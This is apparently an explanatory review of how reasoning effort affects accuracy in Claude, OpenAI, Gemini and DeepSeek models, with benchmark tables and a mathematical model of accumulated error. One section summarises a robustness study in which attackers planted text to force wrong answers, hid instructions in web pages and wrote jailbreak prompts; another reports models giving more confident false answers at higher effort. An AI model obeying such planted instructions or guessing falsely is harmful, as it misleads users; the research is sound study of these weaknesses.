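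In the scratchpad errors, as in the 2025 losses, an explicit demand for more reasoning led to a wrong result. However, the model chose the right command and put it in the wrong place, which a developer can prevent by deleting the instruction.

For Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at high effort, which already provides most of the gain in capability. It says that gains above that level are uneven and depend on the task, and that max is often only slightly better than xhigh. Anthropic gives no scores with this guidance, so it is unclear whether Fable 5.2 gets worse at some tasks above high effort.

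## What do later OpenAI, Gemini and DeepSeek models show?

Later models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek usually score higher when they reason for longer, and most of the drops in their scores are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest exceptions are factual questions, on which several models gave more false answers at higher effort, and a test with images, on which Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse. As with Claude, this evidence comes from benchmarks other than the 2025 task set.

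### o1 as an agent

Gema and colleagues left o1 out of their main experiments, but two other studies from early 2025 tested it at different levels of reasoning. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that repair real software. It uses "overthinking" to mean that an agent relies on its own predictions when it should act and check the result, not that it reasons for too long. Such an agent may plan at length without acting, issue several commands without waiting for the output, or declare the task finished without testing the repair.

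The researchers ran 19 models on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 3,908 attempts from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being told whether each repair had worked. Models with higher average ratings fixed fewer problems. Each extra point was associated with a repair rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 lower among other models. But a weak model is likely to do badly on both measures, so this comparison can't show that overthinking caused the failures.

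The results for o1 alone are more informative because only the effort setting differed. o1 fixed 29.1% of the problems at high effort and 21.0% at low effort. Its average overthinking rating was also lower at high effort, at 2.43 against 2.77. (Cuadron and colleagues write that the low-effort rating was 35% higher, but these figures differ by only 14%.) So despite the paper's title, more reasoning made o1 a better agent and, if anything, more likely to check its ideas against the real software.

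The rating also predicted which attempts would succeed. When the researchers ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower rating, it fixed 27.3% of the problems for $800, compared with a cost of $1,400 for one attempt at high effort. These results don't show whether the behavior behind a high rating causes failure or results from it, since an agent that is already stuck may start planning endlessly or give up early.

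### o1 under attack

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes a model harder to manipulate. They attacked o1-preview and o1-mini in several ways. In one set-up, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker filled the passage with text meant to make the model give a wrong answer, such as 42. In another, the attacker hid instructions in a web page that the model had to read.

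In most of these tests, attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and the success rate approached zero. In a few cases the rate rose before it fell. The researchers think this happened because a model with very little reasoning couldn't carry out what the attacker wanted.

Forty people tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level the model was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level and tried each prompt at the other four levels.

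| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The average numbers of attempts are rough because each level has only 20 successes. If every attempt at a level had the same chance of success, the standard error would be about 2.5 attempts at the lowest level and 5 at the highest, so the increase from 11.0 to 22.6 is about two standard errors of the difference. The success rates of reused prompts show the same trend, but nearly all of the improvement comes by level 3.

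More reasoning didn't help against ambiguous requests for harmful information. An attacker could often reword such a request so that it showed no harmful intent, and answering the new version might not break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute this result to unclear rules and grading more than to a weakness in the model.

Longer reasoning helped o1 ignore an attacker's text, which is also a kind of distractor, but it made the Claude models more likely to be misled by a riddle about an apple and an orange. One likely reason is that o1 had been told what to ignore in the arithmetic tests and could use the extra reasoning to apply that instruction, whereas the Claude models had not been told that the riddle was irrelevant.

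Later work suggests that the benefit isn't universal. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek R1 and other open models can also gain from more reasoning, depending on the setting. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most when a model is already hard to attack.

### GPT-5 on benchmarks and in conversation

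GPT-5 did better on standard benchmarks at each higher effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) combines eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills into one index. GPT-5 scored 44 at minimal effort, 64 at low, 67 at medium and 68 at high. It used 23 times as many tokens at high effort as at minimal.

People who chatted with the model had the opposite preference. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* ranks models by asking users, during their own conversations, which of two answers they prefer. After an adjustment for writing style, GPT-5 ranked 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. Scale AI writes that the pattern is the same without the adjustment, but low and medium then tie for 18th and high is 20th, so the drop from low to medium appears only with the adjustment.

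These rankings measure preference, not accuracy. A user may choose an answer because it is friendlier or easier to read, and not notice that it is wrong. GPT-5 was also unpopular for reasons that probably have little to do with effort. When Scale AI asked annotators to write prompts to compare models, GPT-5 lost to 11 of 12 opponents, but that experiment didn't compare effort levels.

### More false answers to factual questions

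Longer reasoning is less suited to factual questions than to mathematics or coding, because a model can't deduce a fact such as somebody's birthday. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions without web access or other tools. To lengthen the reasoning, they raised the effort setting or the reasoning budget where the developer offered one. For the small open models, they added the word "Wait" at the point where the model would have stopped.

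Most models were prompted to answer only if they were sure, so each response could be correct, false or "I don't know".

More reasoning rarely made the models more accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy hardly changed. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5 improved a little from low to medium effort but not from medium to high.

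False answers changed more. The table shows what happened on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as reasoning got longer.

| Model | Change in false answers, percentage points |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, open-weight) | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini (xAI) | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (a small model trained on R1's outputs) | more than −12 |

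Most of these changes happened because the models became more or less willing to guess. In 95% of the cases where gpt-oss-20b gave a new false answer at higher effort, it had declined to answer the same question at lower effort. Grok-3 mini did the opposite. In 93% of the cases where it stopped giving a false answer, it declined to answer instead of finding the right one.

Only about 5% of gpt-oss-20b's new false answers replaced correct ones, so harmful overthinking in the strict sense was rare. The new false answers still matter to anyone who relies on the model to decline questions it can't answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same problem in Anthropic's tests.

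Zhao and colleagues think that longer reasoning leads to confirmation bias, in which a model invents support for its first guess. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b went from suggesting that somebody received an honour "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of it, without new evidence. The example is convincing, but one supporting statistic isn't. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the average trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The researchers describe this as appearing earlier, but the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared after roughly three times as many tokens.

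They also show mathematically that reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, which limits accuracy, though a model may still need some reasoning to recall facts it did learn. This limit doesn't explain why a model would guess more often instead of declining to answer. That probably depends on how developers reward guessing in training.

### GPT-5.2 and the meaning of "previous"

GPT-5.2's score on the simulated professional tasks in *OccuBench* (2026) rose with each increase in reasoning effort, from 54.7% with no reasoning to 82.2% at the xhigh setting.

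It improved even more in a study of ambiguous words, *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026). In the systems studied, one model writes a draft, another criticises it and a third decides what to do. In one scenario, a patient takes 20 mg of a drug, and the record also lists a "Previous Dose" of 15 mg. The draft recommends raising the dose to 25 mg and has to name the previous dose, which the patient should return to if there are side effects.

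The right answer is 20 mg, the dose just before the proposed change, but a critic who relies on the label in the record would insist on 15 mg. The tested model had to decide whether the critic was right. Ekekezie wrote the drafts and criticisms in advance, so only the final decision could vary.

The test used ten scenarios, each in three versions. In one version the draft was right and the critic wrong, and in the other two the reverse was true. Each model judged every version 20 times at each effort setting. The main score, balanced accuracy, averages how often the model rejects a mistaken criticism and how often it accepts a valid one. A model that always sided with the critic would score 0.5.

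Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 0.156, far worse than if it had ignored the scenarios and guessed. It accepted every mistaken criticism and fewer than half of the valid ones, which suggests that it followed the label. With reasoning effort set to xhigh, it scored 0.942. Longer reasoning corrected quick answers that relied on a bad clue, whereas in the student-grade task it led Claude Opus 4 away from a good clue that its quick answers had used.

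Three of the six models did slightly worse after one increase in effort:

- Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 1.000 at high to 0.980 at max.
- Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.965 at low to 0.941 at high.
- Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.894 when it moved from medium to high.

None of these drops was statistically significant, nor was any other drop across the 15 increases in effort that Ekekezie tested. A second experiment, which removed some labels from the criticism, also found no significant drop. The tests correct for the number of comparisons, which makes them stricter, so they could miss a real drop of two points. Gemini 3 Pro's drop of 0.024 would equal about ten more wrong decisions out of 200 if all of them came from the version in which the draft was right.

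Ten scenarios are also too few to show how the models would handle other ambiguous words. Opus 4.6's scores need particular caution because the model helped write the scenarios.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.1

Reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 with long chains of logic. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on puzzles about which things are in front of or behind others, each written in two logically equivalent versions. Low effort raised accuracy on the original version by 20.6 percentage points compared with no reasoning. At medium and high effort, accuracy stayed close to perfect on chains of up to 1,024 steps. At 2,048 steps, the model at high effort got 94% right on the original version but only 65% on the equivalent one. This drop probably reflects a limit of the model rather than too much reasoning, since the puzzle got longer while the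 effort setting stayed the same.

GPT-5.5 gained much less on a visual test. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), its accuracy rose from 2.4% with no reasoning to 10.6% at the xhigh reasoning setting (from two to nine of 85 items), while the cost per item rose nearly a hundredfold. The study's explanation is that models fail to extract the right evidence from the picture. Longer reasoning can't do much to fix that.

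Sun and colleagues provide the most detailed scores for GPT-5.6. The table shows the percentages for Sol and Luna, two of the three models in the family. The software repair results come from the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, in which the models couldn't look up the official fix.

| Test and model | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, Sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
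| AIME 2026, Luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, Sol | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, Luna | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Terminal-Bench, Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench, Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Software repairs, Sol | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
| Software repairs, Luna | 40.9 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 56.8 |

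With the third model, Terra, included, the four tests cover 48 increases from one effort level to the next. The score rose after 38 of them, stayed the same after four and fell after six. The largest fall was Sol's 3.4 points on Terminal-Bench, which chance could easily explain. Four of the other falls were each one task out of 44 on the software repairs, and the last was 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond.

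One bigger drop appears in the original version of the software repairs, where Luna's score fell by six tasks, from 52.3% with no reasoning to 38.6% at low effort. In the corrected version, its score rose by three tasks between the same two settings, so the drop is unlikely to reflect a general problem with reasoning.

The "none" setting can also be a misleading baseline for an agent. On tasks that Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much. The agent apparently took more steps to make up for the missing reasoning trace.

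The results for agents were less favourable in 2025. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared high effort with low effort for o4-mini, and with no reasoning for three Claude models. Higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite this as effort reducing accuracy in most runs, but "did not improve" also covers runs with no change. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, a count of 21 or more would occur about 20% of the time. The finding is good evidence that higher effort often didn't help these older models as agents, but weak evidence that it reduced their accuracy.

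GPT-6.1 Sol gained a lot from higher effort in November 2026. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave it seven images from inside a simulated apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin with balloons and pendulums. The model had to work out what had been done to the apparatus from outside at each of six steps, and an answer counted only if all six were right. On 200 questions, it got 59.5% right at low effort and 74.0% at high effort, a gain of about three standard errors. Reasoning can therefore help with some image tasks, despite the weak result for GPT-5.5.

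Even here, the effect varied by apparatus. With more reasoning effort, Sol's accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on questions about driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on questions about stress patterns in a transparent material. Each apparatus had only ten questions, so the fall amounts to two questions. With 20 kinds of apparatus, a few falls of that size would be likely even if more reasoning effort never reduced accuracy.

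The evidence on OpenAI's models has several gaps. Sun and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.6 at max effort, and Lin and colleagues compared only two effort levels. GPT-6 Astra's trading strategy scored higher at xhigh than at high, but that result comes from a single run at each level. None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 at several effort levels or repeated the factual questions on a model later than GPT-5, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's newest models still guess more when they reason for longer.

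### Gemini

*Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, reports that in Google's own results for Gemini 2.5, scores in competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science rose with the reasoning budget. Zhao and colleagues also found that raising the budget from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved both Gemini 2.5 models' accuracy on SimpleQA by more than six points, but doubling it from there brought no further gain. At the smallest budgets, the models often couldn't finish reasoning before they had to answer, so the early gain may show only that a very tight limit lowers accuracy.

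The best evidence of a loss comes from Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the same 200 questions where GPT-6.1 Sol improved, Gemini answered 31 correctly (15.5%) at low effort and 16 (8.0%) at high effort. Chance is a poor explanation for the drop. If effort made no difference and the model solved completely different questions at the two levels, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Any overlap between the questions solved would make it rarer.

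Lin and colleagues suggest that higher effort makes a model attend to more details in the images, some of which mislead it. This would resemble the way visual distractors and irrelevant text affect other models. It would also explain why GPT-6.1 Sol gained, since a model that reads the images better would be misled by fewer details.

But the output limit may have caused the fall. The researchers set the same initial limit at both effort levels and, when the first response didn't contain an answer, made another call to get one. A model that writes more at high effort is more likely to reach the limit, so some of its answers may have come from unfinished reasoning. The number of extra calls at each level would show how much this matters.

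Gemini 3.8 Flash's score also seems to depend on the set-up. In a separate run for the paper's main comparison, it got 21.5% on the same questions, higher than its score at either level in the effort test.

The same model also scored six points lower at its highest setting than at its lowest when it wrote a trading strategy, although each setting had only one run. Drops on two different tasks make it more plausible that high effort sometimes hurts this model. But both results come from the smaller Flash tier, so they are weak evidence about Google's larger models. The only result here for Gemini 3 Pro at more than one setting is the small, non-significant drop on ambiguous words, and none of these studies varied effort in Gemini 4.

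### DeepSeek

R1's clearest losses in accuracy in 2025 came when it chose its own reasoning length. Its successor, R1-0528, still used 99 million tokens to complete the eight tests in Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 82 million for GPT-5 at high effort and 50 million for o3. With only one setting for R1-0528, these totals can't show whether it would have done better or worse with less reasoning.

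The next DeepSeek results at several reasoning levels are for V4 Flash, which Sun and colleagues ran on Together AI's servers. None of the studies above varied reasoning length in V3.1 or V3.2, which came between R1-0528 and V4, so it is hard to say when any improvement began.

| V4 Flash, percentage correct | None | Low | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 65.0 | 96.3 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
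| Terminal-Bench | 65.2 | 56.2 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Software repairs, corrected version | 56.8 | 54.5 | 61.4 | 72.7 |

Of the eight models in that study, only V4 Flash scored lower on AIME at its top setting than at a setting below it. The difference is six answers out of 300, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (95% to 99% at high, 92% to 98% at max). Almost every problem was also solved at low effort, so more reasoning had little room to improve the score.

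The larger fall on Terminal-Bench, from 65.2% to 56.2% (eight of 89 tasks), occurred when reasoning was switched on, not when it was lengthened. It could also be chance, because each task had only one run per setting. From low effort upwards, V4 Flash improved at every step on both agent benchmarks.

The newer V4.1 Flash also appears to improve with effort. Wei et al. cite DeepSeek's own figures, in which raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased the model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. The model used about 2.5 times as many tokens, and a typical AIME answer grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. The gain is large, and the reasoning did get longer, which named effort levels don't guarantee. However, the average can rise even if the score on one benchmark falls, and longer reasoning is most likely to help on reasoning benchmarks.

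## What could make the losses fade, and what could make them last?

Nobody is known to have rerun the 2025 tasks on newer models, so a forecast has to rest on an explanation of the losses. If models lost accuracy because they couldn't yet ignore distractors, stronger models should do better. If every extra step of reasoning adds a chance of error, even the strongest models should lose accuracy when a user makes them reason for too long.

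### Larger models that recovered

The closest precedent is the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. It drew 99 submissions, of which 11 won prizes (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). One winning task redefined familiar symbols, for example setting π to 462, and asked questions that required the new meaning. Another inserted "not" into ordinary quiz questions. The organisers think larger models did worse on four of the 11 tasks, including the one with "not", because each contained an easier task that a model could do instead of the real one.

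*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on all 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. With this model included, accuracy still fell as models got larger on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout.

A tentative explanation for why losses fade in larger models is that small models guess because they can do neither the real task nor an easier, distracting one. Medium-sized models can do only the easier task, so they answer wrongly. Large models can do both and ignore the easier one. Claude's losses on the counting questions might fade in the same way if a stronger model can notice the numbers in a riddle without using them.

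But the recovery was often incomplete. On many of the six tasks, the largest model was still no better than the smallest, and on the questions containing "not", even the best model scored close to chance. Some trends also reversed for the worse. McKenzie and colleagues found that on a test of resisting instructions hidden in the input, models improved with size at first and then declined.

The precedent is also weak evidence about reasoning length, because Gema and colleagues found little inverse scaling with longer reasoning on these same tasks. Writing out intermediate steps greatly improved PaLM's accuracy on five of the six tasks for which Wei and colleagues report detailed results. The errors of larger models in 2022 and of Claude in 2025 therefore probably had different causes.

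A direct test would be to give the counting questions to a small and a large model from the same current family at every effort level. If the larger model loses less accuracy, the precedent holds. In the 2025 results, Opus 4 lost much less accuracy than Sonnet 4, which fits the precedent, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Learning when to stop

Training could remove the losses more directly. In the method DeepSeek used for R1, the model writes responses to a problem and a program checks each final answer, with a symbolic calculator for mathematics or a set of tests for code. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training then makes responses like the correct ones more likely. According to Raschka, DeepSeek also tried using the reasoning trace in the reward but found it didn't help.

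The model ends its trace by writing a marker, and it learns where to put that marker as it learns everything else, through training. If responses that stop early are right more often on some kind of question, the model learns to stop early on such questions.

Developers can also influence length deliberately. A length penalty lowers the reward slightly for each token the model generates. To teach effort settings, a developer can put the name of the setting in the prompt and use a larger penalty for low effort than for high. A model with separate thinking and non-thinking modes learns from some examples with a trace and some without. With adaptive thinking, the model learns from the reward when skipping the trace lowers accuracy. The leading companies don't publish their full training methods, so these general descriptions may not match what any one company does.

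The invented figures below show how a length penalty can be used to train a model for two effort settings at once. The reward is the share of correct answers minus a penalty per 1,000 tokens, which is 0.05 at low effort and 0.01 at high effort.

| Question and trace | Tokens | Correct | Reward at low effort | Reward at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, short trace | 2,000 | 80% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
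| Hard problem, long trace | 10,000 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Apple and orange, short trace | 200 | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Apple and orange, long trace | 5,000 | 88% | 0.63 | 0.83 |

On the hard problem, the model learns to write a short trace at low effort and a long one at high effort. On the counting question, the short trace earns more reward at both settings, even without a length penalty, because it is right more often. Rewarding correct answers therefore discourages harmful overthinking, as long as the training set contains questions that cause it.

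Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, showed this on a small scale. They trained a GPT-2 model to work out sums in different numbers of steps. On sums with 24 additions, it was 96% accurate with five steps and 68% with 24. The model initially used each length equally often, but when the researchers rewarded it only for correct answers, it increasingly chose five steps. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports that different training algorithms led a model to a similar length on the same task, which suggests that the exact training method matters little. The length grew with the difficulty of the problem.

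Explicit pressure to be brief is less precise, because it can shorten correct responses as well as incorrect ones. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) trained models to prefer shorter responses. Most of the reduction in length came from incorrect responses, which were longer to begin with, but correct ones also became 10–25% shorter.

Training of this kind helps most when the model controls how long it reasons. A user who selects max effort for an easy question may still get a long trace, unless the model treats the setting as an upper limit, as the GPT-5.6 models do. Prompts full of plausible but irrelevant numbers may also be rare in training data. When Lee and colleagues trained models on noisy prompts, accuracy on those prompts improved but remained far below accuracy on clean ones.

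Testers would need token counts as well as scores to tell whether training has worked. If a current model at max effort answers the apple-and-orange question correctly in a few hundred tokens, it has learned to stop early. If it writes 10,000 tokens and still answers correctly, it has become harder to distract. Only a drop in accuracy as traces get longer would show that the old problem remains.

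### Larger budgets for newer models

Newer models also seem to make better use of extra computation. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Their main experiment covered Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in each attempt it could use a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens and submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, it received feedback after each submission on how well it had done.

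The table shows how much the average score rose between the limit testers usually set and the larger limit in this study. Where testers use a range of limits, the table gives the highest limit in that range.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
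| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than the newer ones, although the study used only 12 of its problems. Across the benchmarks, newer models solved harder tasks, and on all but HealthBench they also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently.

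These results are much weaker evidence about harmful overthinking than they may appear. The researchers capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens for each call to the model, so a larger budget allowed more calls, more tool use and more attempts, but not a longer single trace. They also credited each attempt with its best submission so far, which means the accuracy curve could level off but not fall. If a model submitted the right answer after 10,000 tokens and replaced it with a wrong one after 50,000, the task still counted as solved.

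In a secondary analysis of the attempts without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers and scores didn't fall. So at least some of these models still abandoned good answers as they kept working, though the analysis doesn't separate the effect of length from that of repeated submission.

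The study's data could provide a better test. Scoring the answer each model held at every point in its budget would produce a curve that can fall as well as rise. If Opus 4's curve fell late in the budget and Opus 4.6's didn't, that would be good evidence that the losses are fading.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports larger effects on hacking tasks. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that would take roughly 14 hours. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the task set. AISI doesn't break these reversals down by token budget, and some may be due to chance.

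Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models can use more computation either by doing more on a given task or by taking on larger tasks, which would also take a person longer. Much of the gain on hacking tasks seems to come with larger tasks, since AISI found that even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens needed more of them on tasks that take people longer. A model that can work productively for 50 million tokens on a day-long task may still abandon the right answer if it reasons too long about a question that needs only 50 tokens.

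### Beyond the lengths used in training

Top effort settings may behave differently from lower ones because they can take a model past the lengths used in its training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, separates gains within those lengths from gains beyond them. A model trained with traces of up to 100,000 tokens shows only the ordinary kind of gain if it stops improving at that length. If it is still improving at a million tokens, it shows what Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

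Tillman sets the boundary at N, the amount of computation per task below which 99% of all training computation took place, so that a single unusually long training task doesn't change the classification. Tillman describes extrapolation by its ceiling, the multiple of N at which gains stop, and its slope, which compares gains beyond N with those the earlier trend predicts.

Suppose a model scores 80% at N, and its earlier trend predicts 90% at ten times N. If it scores 84% there instead, it has gained four of the expected ten points, so the slope is 0.4. A score of 80% would give a slope of 0, and 78% would give −0.2, which is inverse scaling.

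Tillman places o1 and R1 among the models that improved only within the reasoning lengths they were trained on, and thinks companies began to master extrapolation beyond those lengths within the past year, perhaps only in some domains. If so, the highest reasoning settings should help older models little or not at all, and newer models should keep improving up to longer lengths. Flat scores between xhigh and max, such as Opus 5's on FrontierBench, could mean that the model has passed the length where its gains stop, or that the benchmark's remaining tasks are too hard for it.

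The distinction probably doesn't explain the losses of 2025, because those occurred at ordinary lengths. In that study, Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy on the counting questions with budgets of at most 16,384 tokens. It used about 14,000 tokens on an average hard problem in *OptimalThinkingBench*. Practice with longer traces might therefore improve results at max effort without making a model any harder to distract.

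Companies don't publish how long their training traces were, so outsiders can't check whether scores level off or fall near that length. A decline that always started there would support the idea that models do badly at lengths they haven't practised, but one that started at much shorter lengths would need another explanation.

### More steps, more chances to err

Wu and colleagues make the best-developed argument that the losses will last. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds chances for error, so accuracy is highest at an intermediate number of steps.

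Their simplest version describes a sum with T additions, which the model works out in N equal steps. At each step, the model has to pick the right part of the problem and then calculate it correctly. The chance of picking the wrong part is T/C, where C is the size of the largest problem that the model's training has prepared it for. The chance of miscalculating is T/(N × M), where M stands for the model's ability and equals the number of additions at which a single step is certain to fail. The final answer is right only if every step is, so, leaving out a constant factor, accuracy is

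A(N) = [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(N × M))]^N

and the best number of steps is

N* = T × Z / (M × (Z + 1)), with Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e)

Here W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which gives the number w for which w × e^w equals the value in brackets.

Take a sum with 100 additions and a model with M = 200 and C = 10,000. The chance of picking the wrong part is 1% at every step. If the model does everything in one step, it has a 50% chance of miscalculating. With four steps, each has 25 additions and a 12.5% chance of a miscalculation, so each step succeeds 86.6% of the time (0.99 × 0.875) and all four succeed 56.3% of the time. The formula gives Z ≈ −1.149 and N* ≈ 3.9, so the best whole number of steps is four. The table compares this model with one that is twice as able (M = 400).

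| Steps | Accuracy, M = 200 | Accuracy, M = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 55.1% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 74.2% |
| 10 | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| 20 | 49.3% | 63.6% |
| 50 | 36.6% | 47.1% |

The stronger model is more accurate at every length, but its accuracy peaks earlier, at two steps. Its accuracy also falls more between its peak and 20 steps, by 11.4 points compared with 7.0 for the weaker model. If real models behave like this, better models will score higher but still lose accuracy when they reason too long.

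Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on hard competition problems. The reasoning length that gave the highest accuracy fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to four for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, accuracy at the best length was as much as 40 points higher than at the longest.

That gap probably overstates the cost of length. The researchers used 30 questions per model and chose the best length after seeing the results, which favours lengths that did well by luck. The longest solutions may also include attempts that were already going wrong. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) has the same problem, because it ranked several traces for the same question by length. Across its benchmarks, the longest traces scored 5.4 to 18.8 points below randomly chosen ones on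 average. The GPT-2 experiment is better evidence of cause, because the researchers could set the number of steps, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the task was only addition.

Other work supports an optimal length. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that accuracy peaked at a certain number of reasoning tokens across various tasks and models. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives an optimal length by treating reasoning as a series of choices between a few options, and also concludes that this length gets shorter as models improve. It criticises Wu and colleagues' account for depending on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty.

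The most doubtful assumption is that the model never repairs a mistake. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as another way of dividing up the task, but a check that catches errors changes the calculation. If the model with M = 200 caught nine in ten of its wrong choices without any extra work, the best length would rise from four steps to about 12, and accuracy at that length would be 59%.

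Real reasoning models catch some of their mistakes, and they often stay accurate when they reason for longer. The models in the 2025 study did not become less accurate on school arithmetic as their reasoning grew longer, and Opus 5.5's accuracy on LegalBench barely changed when it wrote about six times as many reasoning tokens. If every extra step added even a small risk of an uncorrected error, accuracy should have fallen in both cases. Accumulated error therefore can't fully explain why models miscounted an apple and an orange. The distractors must have made the extra steps riskier than usual, and training could change that.

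The two views lead to different predictions about questions that a model already answers correctly with little reasoning. If errors accumulate unavoidably, accuracy on these questions should fall in every generation of models once the reasoning trace is long enough. If a new model stayed near 100% while its traces grew tenfold, the accumulation of errors would no longer matter much in practice, even if accuracy still declined at lengths nobody uses.

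### Answers that are hard to check

Losses might also last longer on some tasks than on others. The training method described above started with mathematics and code because it needs answers that a program can mark. A program can't mark a prediction about an unusual student or an opinion about being shut down in the same way, so training may do less to correct reasoning that makes these judgements worse. Training on mathematics may even teach models to treat irrelevant details as relevant, because most numbers in a school problem matter.

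Some results fit this idea. Extra computation helped less on HealthBench, which scores medical conversations against criteria written by doctors, than on the other benchmarks, and models moved away from a good answer most often there. AISI similarly reports that gains look strongest where agents can check their own work, as in code, hacking and mathematics.

But AISI's observation concerns feedback while the model is working, not rewards during training. A coding agent can run a test and fix what fails, however it was trained. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest other explanations for HealthBench, including that the questions depend on knowledge the models lack, or that the model grading the answers can't detect further improvement. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models also had no tools to check their work, yet scores rose by 8.3 points even in the attempts without feedback.

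The 2025 results are a bigger problem for the argument, because the Claude models' clearest losses came on counting questions, whose answers a program can easily check. The losses may depend on whether the training set included similar questions, not on whether the answers can be checked. Results were mixed across models on predicting grades, which takes more judgement.

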